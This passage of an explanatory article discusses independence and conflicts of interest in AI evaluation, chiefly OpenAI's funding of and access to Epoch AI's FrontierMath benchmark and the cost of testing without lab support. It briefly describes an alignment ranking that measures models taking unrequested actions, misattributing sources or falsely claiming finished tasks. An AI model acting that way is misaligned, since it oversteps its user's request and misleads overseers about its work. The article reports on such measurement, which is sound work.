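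The income has also paid for a service that is free to the public and expensive to run. Yupp, a rival with the same business model, offered free access to many models and sold evaluations to AI labs. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but closed on 31 March, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). There may be room for only a few such companies, which would leave developers and readers with few alternatives if one lost its independence.

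Arena and Artificial Analysis have both recently started to score safety, and a bad safety score could harm a customer more than a low coding score. Arena's new alignment ranking measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in its first results, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

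### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known conflict of interest in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of original mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished, which was supposed to keep them out of training data. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored more than 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on FrontierMath to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

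In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch writing as "meemi" complained on the forum LessWrong that many people who worked on the benchmark had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

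Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them.

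Epoch soon disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. That set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score, so nobody outside OpenAI could check the result at the launch. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

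That test came in April 2025, after o3's public release, and o3 scored about 10%. The gap was not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better agent software, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The model had also changed between the announcement and the release. Even so, readers learned four months after the headlines that the launch score was more than twice the independent one.

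Under the promise not to train on the problems, OpenAI could still use them to choose between versions of its model, which its rivals could not do.

The held-out set was a useful but small change. OpenAI had 250 problems in full and lacked the solutions to another 50. If a model truly solves about 25% of problems of this kind, the standard error of the gap between its scores on the two groups is √(0.1875/250 + 0.1875/50), or 6.7 percentage points. Epoch could notice a gap of 13 points or more, so it could catch a model that had memorized most of the solutions but not one that had gained a few points.

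Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and access at the start of future projects, and it now describes OpenAI's role on the benchmark's page. OpenAI also paid for the harder Tier 4, which has about 50 problems, but this time Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of them from OpenAI. Withholding these problems makes recent results more believable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers the whole set, the model missed only about one problem, so it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

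OpenAI paid for a benchmark that Epoch might not have been able to afford, and other researchers have since used it. The main damage came from the secrecy. If readers of the o3 launch coverage had known who owned the problems, they could have decided how much to trust the score.

### The cost of doing without the labs

An evaluator could refuse both early access and the labs' money. It would buy access on launch day like any other customer and publish when its tests finished.

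The delay might be quite short. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting. At that rate, the 6,250 attempts in the current index would take 2,000 hours, or 20 hours with 100 running at once. Usage limits for new customers could slow the test, and staff need time to review the results. Still, early access saves a day or two on tests that a computer can run and grade. That time matters to the press, as the launch of Astra showed, but much less to a business that will use the model for a year.

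Reasoning models and long agent tasks have made testing far more expensive than it was in 2024. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that startups and academic labs were already struggling to afford it. The Latent Space interview suggests that even Artificial Analysis relies on both paid access and access provided by labs.

In October, the ten highest-scoring models on the index cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. At those rates, 6,250 attempts would cost between $6,000 and $81,500 for each model. Claude Fable 5.2, at $26.54 per task, would cost about $166,000. These estimates are probably too high, because most of the attempts are short questions and the published average seems to give more weight to long tasks. However, evaluators often test a model at several effort settings, which adds to the total.

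Even at $81,500 each, testing 50 new models a year would cost about $4 million, under 5% of Arena's annual revenue. A university department couldn't easily pay that, but a foundation or a government could. Writing new tests would cost more, going by Heiner's estimate of $15 million for a single coding benchmark.

An evaluator without lab income can therefore check existing benchmarks fairly cheaply but will struggle to build new ones. This is a reason for labs to help pay for tests without choosing who writes them. For example, labs could contribute to a common fund according to their size, and an independent board could award the money. No single lab would then own the problems, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

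### Philanthropy and governments

METR takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations and relies mainly on donations. It still depends on the labs' cooperation, since it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. Donors who give because they fear AI may also prefer results that show dangerous abilities growing quickly, and METR's time-horizon graph has pleased people who share that fear. METR has a habit of publishing the measure's weaknesses, which is a good sign that it resists this pressure.

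Government evaluators don't need customers or donors. The UK AI Security Institute can pay for expert staff and has tested many models before release under voluntary agreements. A lab that disliked its findings could therefore stop cooperating, just as it could stop giving a private firm early access.

Governments also have a stake in which country's models look best. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the result as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may well have been sound, since independent evaluators also ranked American models ahead, but a Chinese buyer would have had as much reason to be suspicious of them as a reader would of OpenAI's launch table.

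Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to give it access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. These evaluations could produce independent safety results that don't depend on a developer's voluntary cooperation. They won't produce a ranking of coding models, because the power exists to check compliance and investigate serious risks.

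A publicly funded evaluator wouldn't need special powers to produce ordinary capability scores. It could buy access anonymously, run the same tests on every model and publish within a few days of each launch, though developers would still get the first news coverage. Governments could protect it from political pressure by fixing its budget for several years and letting researchers from several countries choose the tests.
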